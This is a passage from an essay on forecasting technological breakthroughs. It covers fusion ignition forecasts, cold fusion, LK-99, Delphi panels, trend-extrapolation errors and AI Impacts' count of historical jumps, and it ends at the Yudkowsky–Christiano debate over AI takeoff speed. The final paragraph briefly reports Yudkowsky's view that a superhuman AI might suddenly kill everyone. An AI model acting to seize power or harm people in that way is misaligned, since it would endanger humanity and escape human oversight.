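According to LLNL, the team forecast a 50.2 per cent chance of ignition for the new design, against 17.3 per cent for the 2021 design, and showed the forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On 5 December 2022 the new design released 3.15 MJ, a target gain of 1.5.

Later accounts give other figures. Kustowski and colleagues put the chance at 48 per cent for the new design and 7 per cent for the old one. The team's 2025 paper in *Science* gave 74 per cent for the new design, but Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that changes to the model's physics after the shot had raised the figure from about 50 per cent. The 74 per cent figure may well be a better estimate, but only the earlier one was a forecast, because the team already knew the result when it made the revision.

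A single success that was given a 50 per cent chance is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a person tossing a coin would have scored as well. Kelli Humbird, one of the modellers, said, "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." The comparison between designs is more informative, because the same method had given the earlier design a much lower chance. Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the new design also agreed with their predictions.

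The 2022 forecast did better than the 2009 promise partly because it required less extrapolation. In 2009 the modellers were extrapolating from lasers with less than a hundredth of the energy, whereas in 2022 they were adding 8 per cent to the energy of a design that had already come close to the threshold. The 2022 modellers also had measurements of how shots vary, so they could give a probability instead of a single yield for a well-made capsule. Combining simulations with data from past shots had already improved predictions in ordinary cases. Kawamoto (2021), in *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions*, reports that errors of up to 110 per cent fell to below 7 per cent.

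The method still depends on the simulation responding correctly to each flaw, and on future flaws resembling past ones. Four shots are unlikely to include a rare defect. Modellers may not notice a wrong equation if they can compensate for its error by assuming extra flaws. Yields from the same design also still vary. LLNL (2026) reports a yield of about 8.6 MJ, a gain of 4.13, in April 2025 from a design that had previously yielded 5 MJ. The laboratory credits a better target and better laser delivery.

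None of this fulfils Bhabha's forecast. The 2022 shot produced more energy than the laser light carried, but the laser drew about 300 MJ from the electricity grid, roughly a hundred times the fusion yield.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water using an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. Their cells seemed to give off more heat than the current supplied, and more than they thought any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

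In known fusion reactions, two deuterium nuclei release about 3.7 million electronvolts on average, and roughly half of the reactions give off a neutron. One watt of fusion heat should therefore come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone nearby. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands, at least ten million times too few. They suggested that an unknown nuclear process made most of the heat, but the missing neutrons also supported a much simpler explanation, that they had measured the heat wrongly. They were looking for a small difference between the energy entering and leaving an open cell, and their result depended on assumptions about how evenly the liquid was heated and what happened to the gases that bubbled off.

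Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the cold fusion experiment within weeks. A group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, then withdrew the claim when it found that its detector was reacting to heat. Careful attempts at Caltech, MIT and Harwell found nothing, and in November a US Department of Energy panel concluded that the evidence was unconvincing. Supporters replied that the failed cells had not absorbed enough deuterium. A failed replication can't fully answer that objection when the original experimenters can't say exactly what makes a cell work, but it does mean that nobody can rely on the effect. A team funded by Google searched again for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no sign of cold fusion.

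### The hafnium isomer

Hafnium-178 has an isomer, a long-lived excited state of the nucleus, with a half-life of 31 years. By 1999 physicists had measured its energy at 2.4 million electronvolts, which means a gram of the pure isomer contains as much energy as about 300 kilograms of TNT. That year Carl Collins, at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues reported that X-rays from a dental machine made a sample decay about 4 per cent faster. If X-rays could trigger the decay, somebody might build a small but very powerful bomb.

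A 4 per cent change in a weak, naturally varying signal is easy to mismeasure, and the reported effect was far larger than expected from nuclear theory. A team at Argonne National Laboratory repeated the test with a much more intense X-ray beam and saw no change. Its upper limit on the effect was orders of magnitude below Collins's result. When Collins's group argued that the important X-rays were at lower energies, the Argonne team tested those too and again found nothing. Later positive reports came from groups that included Collins. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, still paid for further work.

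Collins, like Rutherford and Soddy in 1903, knew of a store of energy but had no reliable way to release it faster. The experiments ruled out a strong trigger at the X-ray energies they covered, but not every possible trigger.

### Superconductors above 90 K

While these promised jumps were failing, superconductivity research produced one that hardly anyone had expected. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a critical temperature. The first one, mercury, discovered in 1911, had a critical temperature of 4 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero). By 1973 the record had risen to only 23 K, about a third of a degree a year, and it stayed there for over a decade.

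Theory seemed to explain why progress was slow. In the standard account, published in 1957, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. When the binding is weak, the critical temperature is roughly

T = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ)

where Θ expresses the speed of the vibrations as a temperature and λ is the strength of the binding. If Θ is 300 K and λ is 0.4, T comes to 28 K. Many physicists took about 30 K to be a practical ceiling, because they expected a material with much stronger binding to rearrange its atoms instead of superconducting. But raising λ only from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts the answer to 46 K. The supposed limit depended heavily on an estimate of how strong the binding could get.

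In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 30 K in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Early in 1987 teams led by Paul Chu in Houston and Maw-Kuen Wu in Alabama replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K. Other laboratories confirmed the result within weeks. The material was easy to make, and liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, was cold enough to test it.

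The ceiling was wrong in two ways. Most physicists think something other than ordinary vibrations binds the electrons in these copper oxides, though they still disagree about what. The ceiling was also too low for ordinary vibrations, which were later found to produce superconductivity at 39 K in magnesium diboride and at about 200 K in hydrogen sulfide under enormous pressure. Like the Soviet calculation that a reactor needed enriched uranium, the argument applied only to the arrangements people had considered.

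### LK-99 and the forecasting markets

In July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and their colleagues in Seoul announced a far larger jump. They said that LK-99, a lead mineral with added copper, superconducted at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K, hotter than boiling water. They showed a sharp fall in resistance and a video of a fragment partly floating above a magnet. The recipe needed only common materials and a furnace, so laboratories and amateurs began trying it within days.

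People also bet on the outcome on the forecasting sites Manifold and Polymarket. The price of a successful replication rose sharply around the start of August, after new videos and theoretical calculations that some readers took as support, then collapsed as laboratory results came in. The samples contained copper sulfide, an impurity whose resistance drops abruptly at about 104°C, and ordinary magnetism could explain the partial floating. Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals, which were insulators. The question was largely settled within four weeks.

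The traders responded quickly, but they probably gave the early evidence too much weight. No earlier claim of superconductivity at room temperature and ordinary pressure had survived checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such claim in a hundred is true, that every true claim produces a floating sample, and that one false claim in ten does too. Seeing a sample float then raises the chance that the claim is true from 1 per cent to only about 9. The useful new information came from laboratories trying to make the material, while market prices tracked public opinion from hour to hour.

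### What fission had that the failures lacked

Fission passed two tests early because three independent groups counted the neutrons that a chain reaction needed. Repeating an experiment alone would not have been enough. ZETA produced neutrons run after run, and more runs would only have made its team more confident in a mistake. Measuring the neutrons' direction exposed the mistake because hot gas and accelerated nuclei should give different results. The decisive measurement was the neutron count for cold fusion and the resistance of a pure crystal for LK-99.

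A funder can test a claimed breakthrough by asking which measurement would come out differently if the claim were false, and whether anyone outside the original team has made that measurement. The new copper-oxide superconductors passed easily in 1987, because other laboratories found that they lost all resistance and pushed out magnetic fields. But this test only works once somebody has made a claim. In 1985, a funder could have examined every proposal for a better superconductor and still had no warning of what copper oxides would do.

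## Expert panels and trend curves, and how accurate they proved, 1964 to 2024

A government or company that plans decades ahead has to think about breakthroughs before anyone announces them. In the 1960s forecasters tried to look further ahead without modelling how each technology worked. Some questioned panels of experts repeatedly until their answers converged, and others drew a single trend through a whole series of technologies. Many of the dates they forecast have now passed, so researchers have been able to check the results.

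### The Delphi method

The Delphi method came from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everybody's answers, and answer again. They never meet, so nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or defend an opinion already stated in public. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the method to forecast up to 50 years ahead. About 150 people were approached and 82 replied, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart.

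Gordon and Helmer first asked the science panel to list inventions that the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years, and they sorted the replies into 49 items. In the second round each expert gave the probability that each item would arrive in various periods. From this Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance. In the third round they told the panel where opinion stood and asked dissenters for their reasons, and in the fourth they passed those reasons on. Two of the items developed like this:

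| Round | Correcting hereditary defects by altering genes: median (middle half of answers) | Wide use of drugs to change personality: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The experts moved closer together on both items, but their central date for the drugs shifted by 67 years in a few months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the questions between rounds and some panel members had changed, so they couldn't tell how much of the shift came from argument. Across all the repeated questions, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width.

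Closer agreement helps only if the experts are converging on the right answer. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that groups become more accurate from round to round, but researchers can check this only on questions whose answers they can soon look up. A group estimating an almanac figure has some relevant knowledge to pool, whereas in 1964 nobody had comparable knowledge about when fusion power would arrive.

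The experts recognised that distant dates are uncertain. On average, the middle half of their answers spanned about as many years as remained until the median date. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years away, the middle half typically ran from 1988 to 2024, and a quarter of the panel expected the event after 2024.

Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs. It could only narrow down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present. They had asked for breakthroughs, but somebody on the panel had to think of one and enough of the others had to find it credible. A panel of physicists in 1934 would probably have answered "never" for a nuclear chain reaction, even with Szilard on it, because one extreme answer hardly moves a median. Gordon and Helmer accepted that this objection to using the median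 had some merit. Their remedy was to make dissenters explain their answers, and they thought they should have insisted on this more. It might not have helped Szilard, who had no evidence to offer in 1934.

Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, informally reviewed the 1964 forecasts for RAND. The experts had correctly predicted oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automatic translation. But their median date for controlled fusion power was 1986, and their forecasts for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The space panel had agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable for space projects at the time. Because the experts all relied on the same plans, they were all wrong when governments cut funding.

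The population panel deliberately forecast slower growth than the trend implied. It expected the world's population to grow from about 3.1 billion in 1963 to 5.1 billion in 2000 and 8 billion in 2100. Extrapolating at 2 per cent a year, roughly the growth rate at the time, gives 6.4 billion for 2000, which is closer to the actual figure of 6.1 billion. For 2020 the same extrapolation gives 9.6 billion, but the actual population was 7.8 billion. The panel was right that growth would slow, but it expected this much too soon, and by 2020 the population was already close to its forecast for 2100.

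### Envelope curves

A technology's performance often follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, speeds up as engineers learn what works, and levels off near a physical limit. A forecaster who extends the curve of a mature technology will predict a plateau, and will be wrong if a different technology takes over. The physicist Robert Ayres described a way to avoid this error in *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* (1969). The forecaster plots successive technologies on one chart and draws a smooth line, called an envelope curve, that touches the top of each curve. If every technology reaches ten times the level of the last, and a new one arrives every 20 years, the envelope rises by about 12 per cent a year. When the current technology levels off, the forecaster can then expect a successor and estimate how good it will be without knowing what it is.

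Particle accelerator energies followed an envelope curve for decades, as each type of machine levelled off and physicists invented another. Cockcroft and Walton's machine of 1932 gave protons an energy of about 0.7 million electronvolts. By 1960 the largest accelerators reached about 30 billion, a tenfold increase roughly every six years. That rate did not last. If it had continued until 2008, when the Large Hadron Collider first ran, beams would have reached 3 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, but the collider was designed for 7 × 10¹².

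That comparison is a little unfair, because two beams colliding head-on make far more energy available than one beam striking a stationary target. A single beam would need about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the collider. The forecast is therefore too high by a factor of about 400,000 on the original comparison and 30 on the single-beam equivalent.

Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, fitted one curve to more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No obvious measure gave them a steady trend. By their figures, an arrow from a longbow carried about 110 joules, a musket ball 3,400, and a bullet from a modern rifle 1,700. They therefore combined four properties (the projectile's speed and mass, the range, and the rate of fire) into one score:

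score = k × speed^a × range^b × mass^c × rate^d

They chose the constants so that the score would follow a smooth curve over time, and compared five kinds of curve. The result is a regular trend lasting 800 years. Some of that regularity must come from the fitting, since anyone who can choose both the measure and the curve can often find a match. A better test would be whether the same formula predicts weapons not yet designed.

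Forecasters who use an envelope curve treat breakthroughs as regular events of a typical size. They can anticipate an ordinary replacement, such as one type of accelerator taking over from another, but a new technology that falls on the curve is by definition not a step-change on that measure. The atomic bomb was far above the curve for explosives, which was almost flat in 1940.

### Scoring forecasts for 2000 and 2020

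In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experienced technologists rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent met this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The technologists gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

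A score of 45 per cent is hard to judge, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 innovations, and a list of safe predictions could have scored far higher. Muehlhauser learns more by looking at how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also gave a separate list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they presumably gave each innovation on the main list more than 83 per cent. If so, they were far too confident, though they said that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

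About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, against less than half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 while its cost fell, and he advises forecasters to look for such sustained trends. But trends in other fields also looked strong at the time. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, points out that projecting the historic pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs from 1966 would have predicted far more than happened. Electronics was the only large field where the projection would have been too low.

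A forecaster in 1967 therefore had several impressive trends to choose from, and it is much easier to pick out the lasting one in hindsight. Some knowledge of the mechanisms behind the trends might have helped. Making a transistor smaller also makes it faster and cheaper, whereas an airliner burns much more fuel as it passes the speed of sound.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a more favourable result. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare around 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, mostly published in the 1990s. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a difference similar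 to the one Albright found.

The scoring rules probably raised the scores. A forecast counted as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental system in use. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often put off buying equipment until a war makes them need it, and the rule seems reasonable for judging the technology. The forecasters also disagreed with one another. One source expected no laser weapons on ground or air vehicles, while two others expected aircraft to carry lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft. At least one side was likely to score well, so a planner can't use the group's average to decide whom to believe.

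Kott and Perconti compare their result with a much lower one from Fye and colleagues (2013), who scored forecasts that named a year and required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of that year. A device predicted in 2000 for 2020, for example, had to appear between 2014 and 2026. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this test, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts have a wider window. If the device had appeared in 2008, Fye and colleagues would have counted the forecast as a miss, and Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a success. The two results are therefore compatible, since forecasters may be fairly good at judging what will exist in 20 years but poor at judging when it will arrive.

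Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, reports that analyses for the US Department of Defense found forecasts based on quantitative information more accurate than others. Part of the difference may arise because forecasters tend to have good data about technologies that are already improving steadily, which are easier to forecast.

Another study reviewed by Kott and Perconti checked a 1981 Delphi exercise in which experts predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in 20, so this is only modest evidence of skill.

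| Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, scored by Albright | 33 | average rating of 2 or better out of 5 | about 45% |
| Technology forecasts, scored by Fye and colleagues | up to 10 | date within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Technology forecasts, scored by Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | date within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
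| 18 developments in mental health care | 30 | happened or not, as predicted | 72% |
| 81 military forecasts, scored by Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | working system by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

People also score their own forecasts more generously than outsiders might. The futurist Andy Hines puts his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67 per cent and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for himself. Albright's figure, which came from independent judges, was lower, and Hines found it sobering.

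The percentages in the table all omit technologies that appeared but that nobody on the list had predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this, and consider such a miss just as serious as a false prediction, since an army could face a weapon it had never considered. Percentages also give little weight to rare events. Suppose somebody makes 100 forecasts, two of them about step-changes, and gets 80 per cent of the other 98 right. The difference between getting both step-changes right and getting both wrong would matter a great deal to a planner, but it would only change the score from 80 per cent to 78.

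### Specialists, generalists and simple models

Delphi panels rely on specialists, who may not forecast better than other people. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those 50 years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change.

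For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 political predictions from 284 specialists over nearly two decades. On average, the specialists did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one theory.

Tetlock's result is more worrying for somebody who applies a single untested theory to a new technology than for the physicists of 1940. Mechanism-based forecasts also depend on one theory, but the physicists had equations that experiments had tested, which political theorists do not.

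Tetlock later entered a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year he and his colleagues picked the top 2 per cent of their volunteers and called them superforecasters. Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast, yet they remained unusually accurate in later years, so luck can't explain their scores. They updated their forecasts often and tended to start from base rates.

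But most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, so forecasters soon learned how they had done. Someone predicting a technology 30 years ahead can't practise with such quick feedback, and may have no useful base rate for a step-change. There is little evidence on longer-range forecasts. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

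Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' and models' forecasts of what energy technologies, including solar panels and wind turbines, would cost in 2019. The models extended past costs, either over time or as production grew. The actual costs were within the models' ranges more often than within the experts', and the models' central forecasts were generally closer. However, both methods usually underestimated how far costs would fall, so using both would not have corrected the error.

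Experts have also been too optimistic. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out that for decades experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three. They suggest using expert opinion and trend models side by side. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) review 25 studies of trend extrapolation and note that forecasters still have no generally accepted best method.

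### What a short record costs

A trend forecast is much more useful if the forecaster can say how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with a typical size of K. For solar panels μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so the price falls by about 10 per cent in an average year, but a fall of 22 per cent or a rise of 5 per cent would not be surprising. In this model, progress after a bad year continues from the new, higher cost instead of returning to a fixed trend line.

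The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ and extends that trend for τ years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate, which adds K² to the expected squared error every year and K²τ in all. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only m noisy changes. Its expected squared error is K²/m, and extending the trend for τ years multiplies the error itself by τ and its square by τ². Together these give

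expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead:

with 5 past changes: 10 + 100/5 = 30

with 20 past changes: 10 + 100/20 = 15

The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, which is about 5.5K with a record of five past changes and 3.9K with a record of 20. Even an endless record would leave an error of 3.2K, because nobody can know the future shocks. With only five changes, two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from getting the trend wrong. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the record length m, so it is risky to forecast further ahead than the record goes back. For solar panels, the central forecast is that the price will fall to 37 per cent of its present level in ten years. The typical range is 16 to 84 per cent with five past changes and 21 to 66 per cent with 20.

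A forecaster with a short record also has to estimate K from the same few numbers, and may well underestimate it. To measure the errors against that estimate, we multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 with five changes and 1.12 with 20, which turns the 30 and 15 into 60 and 16.8. Relative to the estimated noise, the typical error is nearly twice as large with five changes as with 20. With three changes, the expected squared error is no longer finite, so the formula does not apply.

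Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the previous five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind, and allowing for this brought the predicted errors close to the actual ones. Errors also shrank as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. If old trends had often stopped applying, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse.

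The researchers had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. This was sensible for a study of technologies that improve, but they chose which ones to drop using each technology's full history. A forecaster in 1960 would not have known that nuclear power belonged with the 13. The tests therefore show how well the method works on technologies that went on improving, and somebody choosing among new ones should expect larger errors.

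Under the model, a step-change is almost impossible. With solar's value of K and five past changes, a 4,500-fold improvement within ten years, as large as the atomic bomb's advance over TNT, would be about ten times the typical error. Farmer and Lafond looked for signs that extreme errors were more common than the model predicts and found few. Their result is good evidence about products such as polyethylene, which makers improve year after year, but much weaker evidence about step-changes, because a radically new technology usually starts its own cost record instead of continuing an old one. For example, TNT prices for 1945 would not have shown the arrival of the atomic bomb.

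## Counting jumps in past technology, and the dispute over AI, 2014 to 2021

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on technologies that went on improving, so their results can't show how often sudden jumps happen. In the mid-2010s, AI Impacts began counting jumps in the history of many technologies to learn whether AI was likely to advance that way. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, explained why this matters for forecasting. A forecaster who expects gradual progress can compare AI's current rate of progress with the distance left to human level, or watch how quickly machines replace workers, but these measurements are much less informative if AI is going to advance abruptly.

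### Measuring a jump in years

Nobody can compare a longer bridge directly with a stronger explosive, so AI Impacts converted every advance into years. The researchers extended the earlier trend and worked out how much longer it would have taken to reach the new level. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 10 metres a year, and a new bridge beat the trend by 500 metres, the discontinuity would be 50 years. For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the calculation uses doublings:

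discontinuity in years = doublings gained × years per doubling

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* applies this to the power of explosives per kilogram. A kilogram of gunpowder in the year 800 was equivalent to about 0.5 kilograms of TNT, and a kilogram of the best chemical explosive of 1942 was equivalent to about 1.8. The Nagasaki bomb was equivalent to about 4,500 kilograms of TNT for each kilogram it weighed.

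1.8 ÷ 0.5 = 3.6, or 1.85 doublings in 1,142 years

1,142 ÷ 1.85 ≈ 620 years per doubling

4,500 ÷ 1.8 = 2,500, or 11.3 doublings

11.3 × 620 ≈ 7,000 years

Grace's first estimate, in 2015, was about 6,000 years. Both figures assume exponential growth. A straight line from 0.5 to 1.8 would put the same bomb nearly four million years ahead. AI Impacts also tried leaving out gunpowder, and reports that all its alternatives gave more than 3,000 years. The jump was enormous on any of these assumptions, though the exact number means little. Chemists would not have matched the bomb around the year 8945, as the trend implies, because chemical reactions don't release that much energy.

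### The same bomb, per dollar

AI Impacts also looked at cost, because some theories of steady progress apply more to value for money than to power per kilogram. Ord's remark that one more Nagasaki bomb probably cost more than the equivalent TNT agrees with its figures, which are in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
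| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| American warheads planned in 2013 | $400 |

These numbers are rough. The $16,800 rests on an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, asked what his bomb had cost, answered about $25 million. The $111,000 spreads a $20 billion programme over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946. The 1920 prices cover only the chemicals in a conventional bomb, which makes the atomic bomb look more expensive by comparison. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices, so it couldn't calculate a discontinuity in years. Still, these figures show nothing like a 2,500-fold improvement. The cost of nuclear explosives did eventually fall from $16,800 to $400, but that took almost 70 years.

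### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

By April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each produced at least a century of progress at once on some measure.

| Event | Measure that jumped |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a 140-character message |
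| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a 140-character message |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest span |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power per kilogram |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic |
| Copper-oxide superconductor, 1987 | highest critical temperature |

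Grace counted an event only if she judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier record. Five more events passed that test, with jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but their earlier records were too noisy, short or sparse to make the jumps remarkable.

About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one large jump. The average rate was about 0.001 large jumps per trend per year, so someone following a typical trend for 50 years would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of seeing one. Large jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points but contributed 14 per cent of the progress.

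AI Impacts had asked the public for examples of sudden progress, and offered a bounty for good ones, so its trends were not a random sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and people nominate 20 of those 50 and 40 of the other 950. A third of the nominated trends will then contain a jump, although the true share is 5 per cent. This is why Grace says that 32 per cent could at best inform an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. Even that bound is not strict, because she didn't count jumps in records too thin to show them clearly. The ten events are also not independent, since four of them come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

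Several famous inventions turned out not to be jumps. Penicillin produced no visible break in American syphilis cases or deaths, partly because an earlier drug already worked well. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a 2008 data point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

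Counting jumps of every size, Grace found an average of 4.6 per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. Only three trends tracked something like net value, which takes account of cost as well as performance. None of them jumped, but with so few trends, and with value hard to measure, jumps could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

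The *Great Eastern* was a passenger steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the ship with the trend for the Royal Navy's biggest warships. Using its usual assumption of linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts calculated that the ship was about 400 years ahead of that trend.

But naval ships had been growing faster and faster, and their sizes fit a hyperbola better. A hyperbola has the form

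size = constant ÷ (T − year)

and becomes infinite in year T, which for these ships was in the late 1860s. Take T to be 12 years after the *Great Eastern*. The predicted size is five times larger once the remaining time has shrunk to a fifth, or 2.4 years. On that curve she was therefore only about ten years early. Grace's own calculation gives 11 or 13 years, and the naval trends, which had eight and eleven discontinuities on the usual assumption, have none on the hyperbola.

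A forecaster in 1858 could have defended either curve. The hyperbola fitted the past better, but it could not have continued because it led to an infinitely large ship. Some forty years passed before anyone built a ship that was larger than the *Great Eastern* by many measures. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable. The jump in size apparently owed more to the ambition of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, than to any new ability to build ships.

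### A jump that two trends foretold

The intercontinental missile is a more encouraging case for forecasters. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, which could cover the distance from Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, compared with about 14 hours for aircraft.

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curvature, the slowest flight that covers a distance R has an average speed over the ground of

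√(g × R ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, which gives 3.6 kilometres a second, or 8,000 miles an hour. A slower rocket falls into the sea. The first one to get across therefore had to be more than twenty times as fast as those aircraft, and Grace points out that even this minimum speed would have put it hundreds of years ahead of the trend.

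She argues that somebody watching both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft, and simple physics gives the speed at which they could serve as transatlantic weapons. A forecast extrapolated from past transatlantic crossings would have missed the jump, because none of those crossings were made by rocket.

Aircraft had overtaken ships in a similar way. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. When an aeroplane first had the range, in 1919, it was four times as fast as the record liner. The transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected sixteen years of fairly ordinary progress in aircraft all at once.

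### Yudkowsky's case from mechanism

Forecasters disagree about what this history implies for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects a sudden jump. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, expects AI to transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. They debated the question online in September 2021, starting from an essay Christiano wrote in 2018, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

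Christiano's essay defined a slow takeoff in a way that people could check, as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the 3 or 4 per cent that was then normal. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its trend, without either doubling, until a superhuman AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because he thought regulation would keep earlier AI systems from changing the economy much.

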